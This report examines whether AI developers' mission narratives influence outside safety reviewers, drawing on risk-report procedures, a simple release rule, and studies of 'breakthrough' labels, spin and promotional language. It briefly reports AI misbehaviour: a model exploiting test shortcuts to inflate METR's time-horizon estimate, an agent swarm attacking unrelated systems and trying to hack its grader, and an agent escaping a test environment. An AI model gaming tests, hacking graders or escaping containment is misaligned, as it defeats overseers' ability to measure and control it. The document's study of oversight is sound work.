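# How AI developers' mission narratives influence safety reviewers

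## How AI systems are reviewed and where a developer's story can enter

In an AI safety review, people outside the team that built an AI system examine the system or the developer's argument that it is safe. The highest-stakes reviews cover "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose models, from companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewers look for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for signs that people could lose control of a system. The practice is only a few years old, and developers mostly take part by choice.

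The same companies describe their work as serving very large goals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about risk procedures, opens with the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as people at most work) "benefits all of humanity". Reviewers hear such statements and often share the outlook behind them. Nobody appears to have directly measured whether this changes their safety judgments, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as auditing and drug approval.

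### Who the reviewers are

Some reviewers work for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the major companies, in some cases before release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend one to two weeks probing the model by hand. They may then run several weeks of expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model, or trials that compare people working with and without it. The staff thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a system as safe.

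The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House had settled in August 2026 on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The government had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

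Outside government, the best-known evaluator (a reviewer that also runs its own tests) is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its goals. Commercial firms are joining them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation practice that Anthropic launched with the consulting firm Accenture. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access inside the company resembles an employee's.

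The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In "confirmation", an assessor checks the developer's own tests and reasoning. In "robustness" work, the assessor applies its own methods to the same safety question. In "supplementation", the assessor provides expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its systems is acceptable, and an outside reader can judge it without testing those systems. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), such a reader gets a copy with few or no redactions and has 30 days to comment in public. The policy requires Anthropic to seek this review when a report covers a model above a high capability threshold and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit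 Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the company's board, has also been able to request a review. The trust had not used this power when the commentator thezvi discussed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### What they receive, and who acts on the result

OpenAI gives some outside teams early versions of a model before release and lets them apply their own methods. METR and Apollo can also read a model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other materials. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and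 can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

A review may produce a test score or a judgment. OpenAI uses "evaluation" only for a particular test or measurement, and "assessment" for a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim. The distinction is useful because a score alone is seldom enough to answer a safety question.

In these arrangements, the developer decides whether to release a system. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leadership to accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. They consider any outside feedback available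 by then, but the timetable does not guarantee that there will be any. The formal external review starts around the time the report goes to the board, after those two have approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. For now, outside reviewers may be commenting on a decision the company has already made and on models already in use.

### What counts as a mission narrative

A mission narrative is a developer's account of why its work matters, including claims that the work is unique, urgent or decisive for humanity's future. Evidence about a system, by contrast, includes test results, records of how the model behaved in use, and demonstrations that a safeguard blocks an attack. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer could say the same thing about its next system, however that system behaved. If it could, the statement gives no information about the current system.

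A developer's narrative can be both true and a serious argument. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This claim about competition between companies may be a good reason for a policy, but it applies equally whether a model behaves well or badly.

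The narrative can also appear in the document under review, alongside the test results. Anthropic commits to explaining in each risk report whether the benefits of its systems justify the risks. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and defends going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must add an analysis of benefits that includes "considerations related to our mission".

### A rule for releasing or waiting

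A simple decision rule shows what a story of this kind could change. Let p be the judged probability of serious harm, H the size of that harm, and V the value of releasing now rather than after more review. Release now if

p × H < V

and otherwise wait. The units are arbitrary, as long as H and V share them. Suppose p is 2%, H is 100 and V is 1. Expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is twice what an early release is worth, so the system should wait. The other rows of the table start from the same case and change what the decision-maker believes. In none of them has anyone run a new test.

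| Belief | p | H | V | p × H | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 100 | 1 | 2 | Wait |
| Dangerous rivals are close, so delay costs more | 2% | 100 | 3 | 2 | Release |
| The developer is of good character, so harm is less likely | 0.5% | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | Release |
| The future of civilization is at stake, so everything counts tenfold | 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | Wait |

Dividing both sides by H gives p < V/H, where V/H is the highest probability of harm that the decision-maker should tolerate. This limit is 1% in the starting case. The story about rivals raises it to 3%, so an estimate of 2% that used to be too high now passes. The story about character leaves the limit at 1% and lowers the estimate below it.

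The claim of civilizational importance multiplies H and V by the same factor, which cancels, so the claim has no effect unless the listener applies it to only one of them. Someone who thinks about the cures and the prosperity, but forgets that the possible disaster has grown by the same factor, raises V alone.

A developer can also bring rivals into the rule in a second way, by arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis". Suppose a rival's product would bring a 1.5% chance of the same harm whatever this developer does. Subtracting that from 2% leaves only 0.5% attributable to this developer, which is enough to reverse the verdict with V still at 1. The claim that delay is harmful is separate from the claim that the harm would happen regardless. Both may be legitimate, but each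 needs its own support. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and it requires explicit approval from the board and the trust when marginal analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

The rule is crude. It assumes that more review would remove all the danger. If review would catch only half of it, waiting in the starting case would avert an expected harm of 1 but also lose 1 through delay, so neither choice would be better. The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 2, which many people would reject when the loss is irreversible.

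### Which questions get asked, and what gets written up

A developer's story can also influence which dangers reviewers investigate, before anyone estimates a probability. Reviewers cannot test for everything, and a danger that nobody investigates never gets a probability. Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays for it, what reaches the public and how people interpret the results. They add that current plans for independent review concentrate on catastrophic risks and give less attention to the harms that AI products do in ordinary use, and they warn of "ideological capture". Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm as well as cyberattacks and stolen models. A reviewer who has accepted a developer's story that AI will decide humanity's future could easily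 regard addiction and self-harm as distractions.

Reviewers can also arrive at a narrow list of questions without being influenced by a developer's story. The AI Security Institute chose its early priorities by looking for the greatest potential harm and for areas where a government had special expertise, which is sensible with few testers and little time. These criteria lead to much the same list as the mission narrative would, so the narrative's influence is hard to isolate.

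A developer's story can also enter through the write-up. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task (in human working time) the model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI recounts that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only the first number would think the model much more capable than a reader who saw only the second. The case shows why OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim a test supports and how they checked that the result is valid.

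Omissions are harder to catch. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. To address this, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with four developers, that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it flagged. Anthropic similarly asks its external reviewers whether the redactions in a risk report are reasonable and whether any are relevant to the reviewer's disagreements.

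### Judging the evidence and deciding on release

Someone has to weigh V before a developer can decide anything, but that person need not be the reviewer. Anthropic asks external reviewers of a risk report whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claims, and what would reduce the risk further. A reviewer can answer the first two questions without knowing anything about the system's benefits.

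METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone. METR still accepted the claim because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

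METR gave one answer about the argument and another about whether its conclusion was true, and its reasons for both concern evidence of risk. V is irrelevant to both. A rival's announcement of a stronger model that week would not have changed the survey's sample size. A reviewer who softened the criticism because of the announcement would have been answering a question nobody had asked, and readers would have had no way of knowing.

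The separation is less clear in some other assignments. Because Anthropic's risk reports contain a judgment that benefits justify risks, a reviewer allowed to dispute "key claims" could reasonably dispute that judgment too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment outright. Elsewhere V is not explicit. OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm, which is the left side of the rule, but compares the remaining risk with an "acceptable" level, and V may already have influenced the choice of that level. A reviewer can then check whether the risk falls below the level without reconsidering the level itself, provided it is defined clearly enough to check against. How a reviewer interprets a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", which OpenAI uses for its safeguards, depends a good deal on the reviewer's sympathies.

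### When a mission is fair evidence

Reviewers should not ignore everything a developer says about its values. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from a company's governance as well as from its models and hardware, and they want auditors to examine how it makes safety decisions, with access to governance records and staff interviews. A developer that will keep monitoring a system after release, and withdraw it when something goes wrong, poses less risk. If a sense of mission makes a developer more likely to do these things, it is relevant to the review.

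By Bayes' rule, a developer's statement should lower a reviewer's estimate of the probability of serious harm from 2% to 0.5% only if developers whose releases turn out harmless are about four times as likely to make it as developers whose releases cause serious harm. A published mission cannot plausibly meet that standard, since a careless company can publish the same words just as easily. A costly delay for the sake of safety, or a record of keeping inconvenient promises, is better evidence. But a reviewer can count that evidence twice, first as a sign of the developer's good character and again in the test results of the safeguards the developer built because of that character.

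A developer's character can most easily sway a reviewer's judgment when nobody can check the developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. The top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, when the paper was written. Until they are, reviewers will have to place some trust in the developer and find some basis for it.

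The story doesn't always favour release. Developers who call their technology decisive for humanity often call it dangerous too, and a reviewer may be swayed more by the danger than by the promise. Suppose a system passes review with p = 0.5%, H = 100 and V = 1. If talk of catastrophe persuades the reviewer to triple H but not change V, expected harm rises from 0.5 to 1.5, which is more than V, and the verdict becomes "wait", again without a new test. Reviewers who share a developer's outlook might therefore be stricter than other reviewers, and that strictness would be as much a sign of influence as leniency would.

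## What AI developers say about their mission

Developers make three main claims about their work: that it matters who builds the technology and their company should be among the builders (uniqueness), that time is short (urgency), and that the outcome will change the course of human history (civilizational importance). They often present these claims as one, but each bears on a different part of the rule for deciding whether to release or wait, and a reviewer can accept one while rejecting the others.

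### Uniqueness

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it, so OpenAI could fulfil its mission without building AGI itself. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

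In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that leaves this promise out. It keeps the sentence about benefiting all of humanity and adds that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's readiness to step aside. OpenAI has also dropped older wording. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) compared with later ones, OpenAI described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. By 2018 it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. There may be good reasons for each revision, but a mission that a company can rewrite is weak evidence of how the company will behave after a system is in use.

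Anthropic has had to explain why people who fear a technology would build it. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies this on research grounds, arguing that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Anthropic conceded that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

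A second argument is about competitors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It also calls commercial success "central to our mission", since it pays for research and gives Anthropic influence over the industry. On this view, even the revenue from a release is a safety benefit, so a reviewer who accepts this reasoning will find it hard to separate V, the value of releasing now, from the company's commercial interest.

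Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company's existence lowers the risk from the whole industry because rivals copy its good practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". As his main example, he says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

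Uniqueness can raise V, because holding back a careful developer would leave more of the market to careless ones. It can also lower p, the probability of harm, if the reviewer believes this developer is more careful. An outside evaluator could check the claim about care by testing several developers' safeguards with the same method. Assessing the Race to the Top requires a dated record of which company adopted each practice first, which companies followed, and whether a new law or customer demand explains the change. It also requires an estimate of how much Anthropic's products pushed rivals to move faster. Amodei's recruiting story is relevant to whether rivals copy Anthropic's practices, but not to the net effect.

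Some companies' stories have little to do with safety. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that advances in AI would bring "tremendous benefits to society", in fields from medicine to climate. He also asked senators, in testimony quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), to balance concerns about national security and abuse of the technology against keeping America's lead. This story can raise V by emphasizing AI's benefits and foreign competition. It gives a reviewer no reason to lower p, because it includes no claim that Nvidia is more careful than anyone else.

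### Urgency

AI developers have usually cited urgency as a reason to build. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years earlier. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also treats urgency as a reason to legislate faster in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

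In September 2026, Amodei turned it into a reason to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two causes for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He does not want development to stop, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

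Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models do show those dangers, so he expects that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is about the pace of a whole industry, but it applies to a single release as well. Let r be the share of the danger that waiting would remove. The rule then becomes: release now if

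r × p × H < V

where H is the size of the harm. With p at 2%, H at 100 and V at 1, an r of 10% means that waiting averts an expected harm of only 0.2, so the developer should release. At 80% waiting averts 1.6, and the developer should wait. Amodei in effect claims that r was close to zero in 2023 and is now large.

Urgency can therefore be a reason to release or to delay. It raises V if delay would lose lives or market position, and it raises p and r if dangers are growing and researchers can use the time. For V, a reviewer would want an estimate of what is lost if this release comes a month later. A forecast that AI will cure most diseases within a decade doesn't provide that estimate, because delaying one model by a month may not delay any cure. For p, incident records and measured rates of progress are relevant. For r, the best evidence would be a list of the faults that developers found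 and fixed during earlier delays.

OpenAI may have some evidence of that last kind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mentioned the pause in a proposal of November 30. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

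In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They call this belief "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on the most capable systems. A reviewer who shares the belief still needs evidence about a particular system to know whether it supports building that system or limiting it.

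Amodei's proposal also gives reviewers a part in the mission, because he wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies are taking enough time over safety. Evaluators who think the plan is humanity's best chance may find it awkward to report that it is failing, especially at the company that proposed it. They might also become harsher, because the plan depends on honest checks. Amodei's essay is too recent for anyone to know which reaction is more common.

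### Civilizational importance

The best-known statements of this claim are two essays that the chief executives published on their personal websites in the autumn of 2024. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman writes that humanity has worked out how to turn sand into computer chips and chips into AI, and that this might prove to be "the most consequential fact about all of history so far". Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a future in which AI has defeated most diseases and doubled the human lifespan.

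In January 2026 Amodei followed it with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay about the dangers. In it he writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Quartz). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. The 2024 essays mostly increase V, and the January essay mostly increases H. Equal increases cancel out, but readers who know only one of these essays could easily increase only V or only H.

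Anthropic observed in 2023 that nearly everyone who has claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong, "often laughably so", which is a good reason to doubt its own claim. It went ahead because it thought the evidence for rapid progress was strong, and much of what it forecast has since happened. Amodei notes that models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. This record supports the general claim that AI is important, but it is weak evidence about H for a given model. To judge H, a reviewer needs to know what the model can do, who will have access to it and what could stop an attack.

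Grand phrases are a small part of what developers publish. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times, phrases about benefiting humanity 18 times, and "ethics" and its variants 7 times. These raw totals rise when a company publishes more, so comparing terms within a year is more useful than comparing years. The 2024 counts suggest that a regular reader of OpenAI's site absorbs far more language about safety and risk than about a grand mission. That language could influence which dangers a reviewer thinks of first, though Wilfley and colleagues did not study readers.

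### How the 2024 essays make their case

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays line by line using critical discourse analysis, which examines how word choice and structure support a speaker's authority. Although the essays differ in style, Barkett found that both use the same four techniques and present their authors' companies as indispensable to a future they describe as inevitable.

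In "self-exemption", an author rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the end of most disease and a lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy. In "teleological naturalization", an author presents the decisions of particular companies as the next step in history. Altman describes a path from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age, and reduces years of disputed research and heavy investment to "deep learning worked".

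In "qualified acknowledgment", the author admits a risk but keeps the same conclusion. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, but immediately adds that "the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to the future to find a way through. Barkett's last technique, "implicit indispensability", depends on what the authors leave out. Neither discusses rivals, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

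The last of these is the hardest to test. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and Barkett counts this restraint as part of the technique. Barkett would presumably have counted frequent mentions too, so it is unclear what Amodei could have written that would not have counted. Barkett also chose two companies for their similar position and included no essay from another industry. The same techniques might appear in any chief executive's essay about a new technology. Barkett suggests extending the comparison to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

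Barkett usefully suggests checking whether an admission of risk narrows the author's later claims. By this standard, some other texts do better than the 2024 essays. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes a scenario in which making AI safe is nearly impossible and the company's job would include working to halt AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei changes his recommendation because of the risks.

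This analysis does not show that the essays persuade anyone. Barkett acknowledges that the method shows how writers use language, and that finding out whether readers accept, resist or reinterpret that language would take different data. In safety reviews, the four techniques are best used as a list of things to look for in a developer's documents, and their effect on reviewers is still unknown.

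### Whether the developers mean it

Developers reply that they believe what they say and that it may well be true. Amodei writes that Anthropic has kept warning about risks even when accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. In November he added that the company had several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Altman and Brockman likewise say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but the companies are describing their own, and nobody outside has quantified them.

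Critics point to what the companies stand to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf also denies that any particular AI future is inevitable. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety "a ruse".

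These are good reasons to have someone else check the developers' proposals, but they do not show that the proposals are wrong. A slowdown could benefit the market leader and also be necessary. Barkett criticizes the essays but does not accuse Amodei of bad faith. Whether developers are sincere matters less to a safety reviewer than the dispute suggests, because honest people can misjudge their own product. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". A reviewer may even be less on guard with a developer who is clearly sincere.

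### Senators and the claim that AI is inevitable

The nearest thing to evidence about listeners comes from Congress. Leach studied six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of about three lines each by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it advance American values.

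The senators described AI as inevitable in much the same terms as the industry. Dally of Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach argues that this belief keeps lawmakers from considering slower development.

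The similarity could come from influence or from prior agreement. Booker used the image at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. He may have picked it up from earlier industry talk or just used a stock phrase. Blumenthal dismissed the pause at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for one. He knew the opposing case but was not persuaded, perhaps because he had accepted the industry's view or because he had watched the companies race.

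Optimism also came from outside industry. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, told senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. About half of the witnesses listed in the paper came from the technology industry, though Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from it. Leach set out to find ideas that serve the industry and gives examples of senators repeating them, but does not count how many senators agreed, disagreed or said nothing.

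A remark about cancer is more suggestive. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped one day to build tools that would help cure cancer, but added that its current systems could not do this. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. One remark by one senator proves little, and Blumenthal may have had another source, but researchers can trace lost caveats. They could do the same for AI safety reviews by counting how many of the caveats in a developer's risk report also appear in the reviewer's account of it. To separate influence from prior agreement, they would also need to record what reviewers believed before reading the report.

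## Whether claims of importance and novelty sway expert reviewers

An experiment can separate influence from prior agreement. Researchers give two groups of readers the same evidence, change the wording or the author's name for one group, and compare the verdicts. If they assign readers at random, the two groups should start with similar beliefs, so a large difference in their verdicts must come from the change. The existing experiments concern drugs, medical research and scientific publishing, not AI safety reviews. Observational studies, which compare cases as they occurred, add weaker evidence on grants, patents and corporate bribery.

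### The word "breakthrough"

Since 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" when preliminary clinical evidence suggests an advantage over existing treatments. That evidence can be as slight as an improvement in a biological marker, whereas "breakthrough" in everyday English means a much larger advance.

*A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues, 2015) tested how members of the public respond to the word "breakthrough". The registry entry, *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, lists 458 participants and five versions of a drug description: one with only the facts, one with "promising", one with "breakthrough", and two with "breakthrough" and a warning. Fox News' *breakthrough drug may not mean what you think* reports that 31% of those who read "breakthrough"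 without a warning thought the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 10 to 16% of those who read it with a warning. Participants also chose between two drugs for a deadly condition, one called a "breakthrough" and the other described as meeting the criteria for that label. LabMedica's *Words That Inappropriately Enhance Perception of New Drug's Effectiveness* reports that 92% picked the "breakthrough". The participants were lay people reading a few lines about an imaginary drug, with nothing at stake.

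Doctors reacted differently. In *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards and Perceptions of the "Breakthrough Therapy" Designation*, Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues (2016) surveyed 692 American physicians, 60% of those they contacted. Each read one of four randomly assigned versions of a mock press release about a lung cancer drug that the FDA had approved because it shrank tumours. The table combines the physicians who agreed "strongly" and "somewhat" with each statement.

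| Version of the press release | Strong evidence of benefit | Improves survival | Would suggest it to patients with late-stage cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alone | 61% | 64% | 93% |
| With "breakthrough" | 59% | 63% | 93% |
| With "breakthrough" and the speed of the review | 55% | 60% | 89% |
| With "breakthrough" and a warning that the effect on survival was unknown | 48% | 50% | 89% |

The word alone made no visible difference, but with about 150 to 180 physicians in each group, the test could have missed an increase of up to eight percentage points in the first column.

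The first row is more worrying than the second. Nearly two-thirds of the physicians who read only the facts believed that the drug improved survival, though the FDA had approved it based only on tumour shrinkage. The warning lowered that share by 14 percentage points but hardly changed what the physicians would do for a patient, perhaps because people with late-stage lung cancer have few alternatives.

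Elsewhere in the survey, 77% of the physicians wrongly thought that the FDA's label meant high-quality evidence of greater effectiveness. When Kesselheim and colleagues asked them to choose between two drugs, 94% chose the labelled one. This resembles the public's result, but the physicians were also told that the other drug had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms, and they may have been responding to that.

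### Favourable write-ups of weak results

Medical researchers use "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a 2014 study in which Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested the effect of spin on 300 clinicians, all of whom had written trial reports, worked as trial investigators or served as reviewers. Each clinician read the abstract (the summary at the head of a paper) of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Half of them, chosen at random, got a version with spin. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial than the other half did (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. Some of them evidently noticed a problem with the report but still thought better of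 the treatment.

Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, objected that Boutron and colleagues had added or removed results of secondary outcomes as well as changing the wording, so their two groups had read different evidence. Shinohara and colleagues therefore changed only the conclusion. They took five published psychiatry abstracts, made sure that every version stated the main result, and randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care doctors to read either an overstated conclusion or a plain one. The two groups' ratings of benefit differed by 0.07 points, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42. Doctors who read the plain conclusion rated it 0.97 points more valid, so the overstatement was noticeable.

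This trial is a cleaner test of wording than the earlier one, and it found almost no effect. It does not refute the earlier trial, since the intervals overlap and the readers and subjects differed. The doctors volunteered from among more than 7,000 who were invited, and those who answer such invitations may read more carefully than most.

A third experiment, conducted mostly with students, found a very large effect. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, wrote four abstracts about a made-up trial of two drugs for back pain. The average benefit was the same in all four, but the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the drugs were equally good) was 0.06 in two abstracts and 0.04 in the other two, either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. One abstract in each pair had spin.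 The 297 people who finished, 81% of them students, rated how far they agreed that one drug was better on a scale from 1 to 7. Without spin, the median rating was 1 for the result at 0.06 and 7 for the result at 0.04. With spin, the median was 6 at 0.06 and still 7 at 0.04.

Spin therefore mattered only when the result narrowly missed the threshold. But the spun abstracts contained extra results for women and for patients who took their medication, the same flaw that Shinohara and colleagues found in the 2014 trial. The plain abstract for the result at 0.06 also included a statement that the difference was not significant, which the spun version left out. The jump from 1 to 7 between two nearly identical results is just as striking, and a conventional label caused it without any promotional language.

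Spin swayed patients and carers more than it swayed the clinicians in the 2014 study. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron and colleagues found that, among 900 members of an online patient community, spin raised the rated chance of benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points out of 10. Expertise may explain the difference, but the comparison is loose because the patients and carers read news stories, while the clinicians read abstracts.

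### Promotional words in grants and patents

Grant reviewers are experts who judge a plan before anyone has carried it out. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique", "urgent" and "revolutionary", appeared in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. They compared similar applications from similar applicants, accounting for past publications, earlier grants, age, gender and field.

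One more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. For an application with the median density of one promotional word per hundred, that corresponds to a rise in the estimated chance of success from about 15% to about 20%. The paper's headline figure, "up to a doubling", compares the least promotional applications, with an estimated chance of 11%, to the most promotional, with 21%. By the paper's own coefficient, a difference that large corresponds to about two more promotional words per hundred. The pattern was similar in 3,210 applications from one university to two American government funders. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reported the same link for biomedical grants, but it came from largely the same team and reused existing data.

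No reviewer in this research read two versions of an application. Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral ones, but only a language model scored the altered texts. It rated them less positive, as expected, because the replacements removed positive words. The list of promotional words is also a weakness because it includes "reproducible", "detailed", "international" and "senior", which can be plain descriptions of a good project. An application that uses "reproducible" more often may discuss reproducibility in more detail.

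Counting promotional words in the same way gives the opposite result for patents. *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (Zhao, Zhang and Peng, 2026) covers 2.7 million US patent applications from 2010 to 2023. Each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point lower chance of a patent being granted. Among matched applications, the fifth with the fewest promotional words succeeded 5.5 percentage points more often than the fifth with the most. Promotional language was associated with less success in seven of eight technical areas, and with slightly more success in the eighth, electricity, which includes semiconductors and communications.

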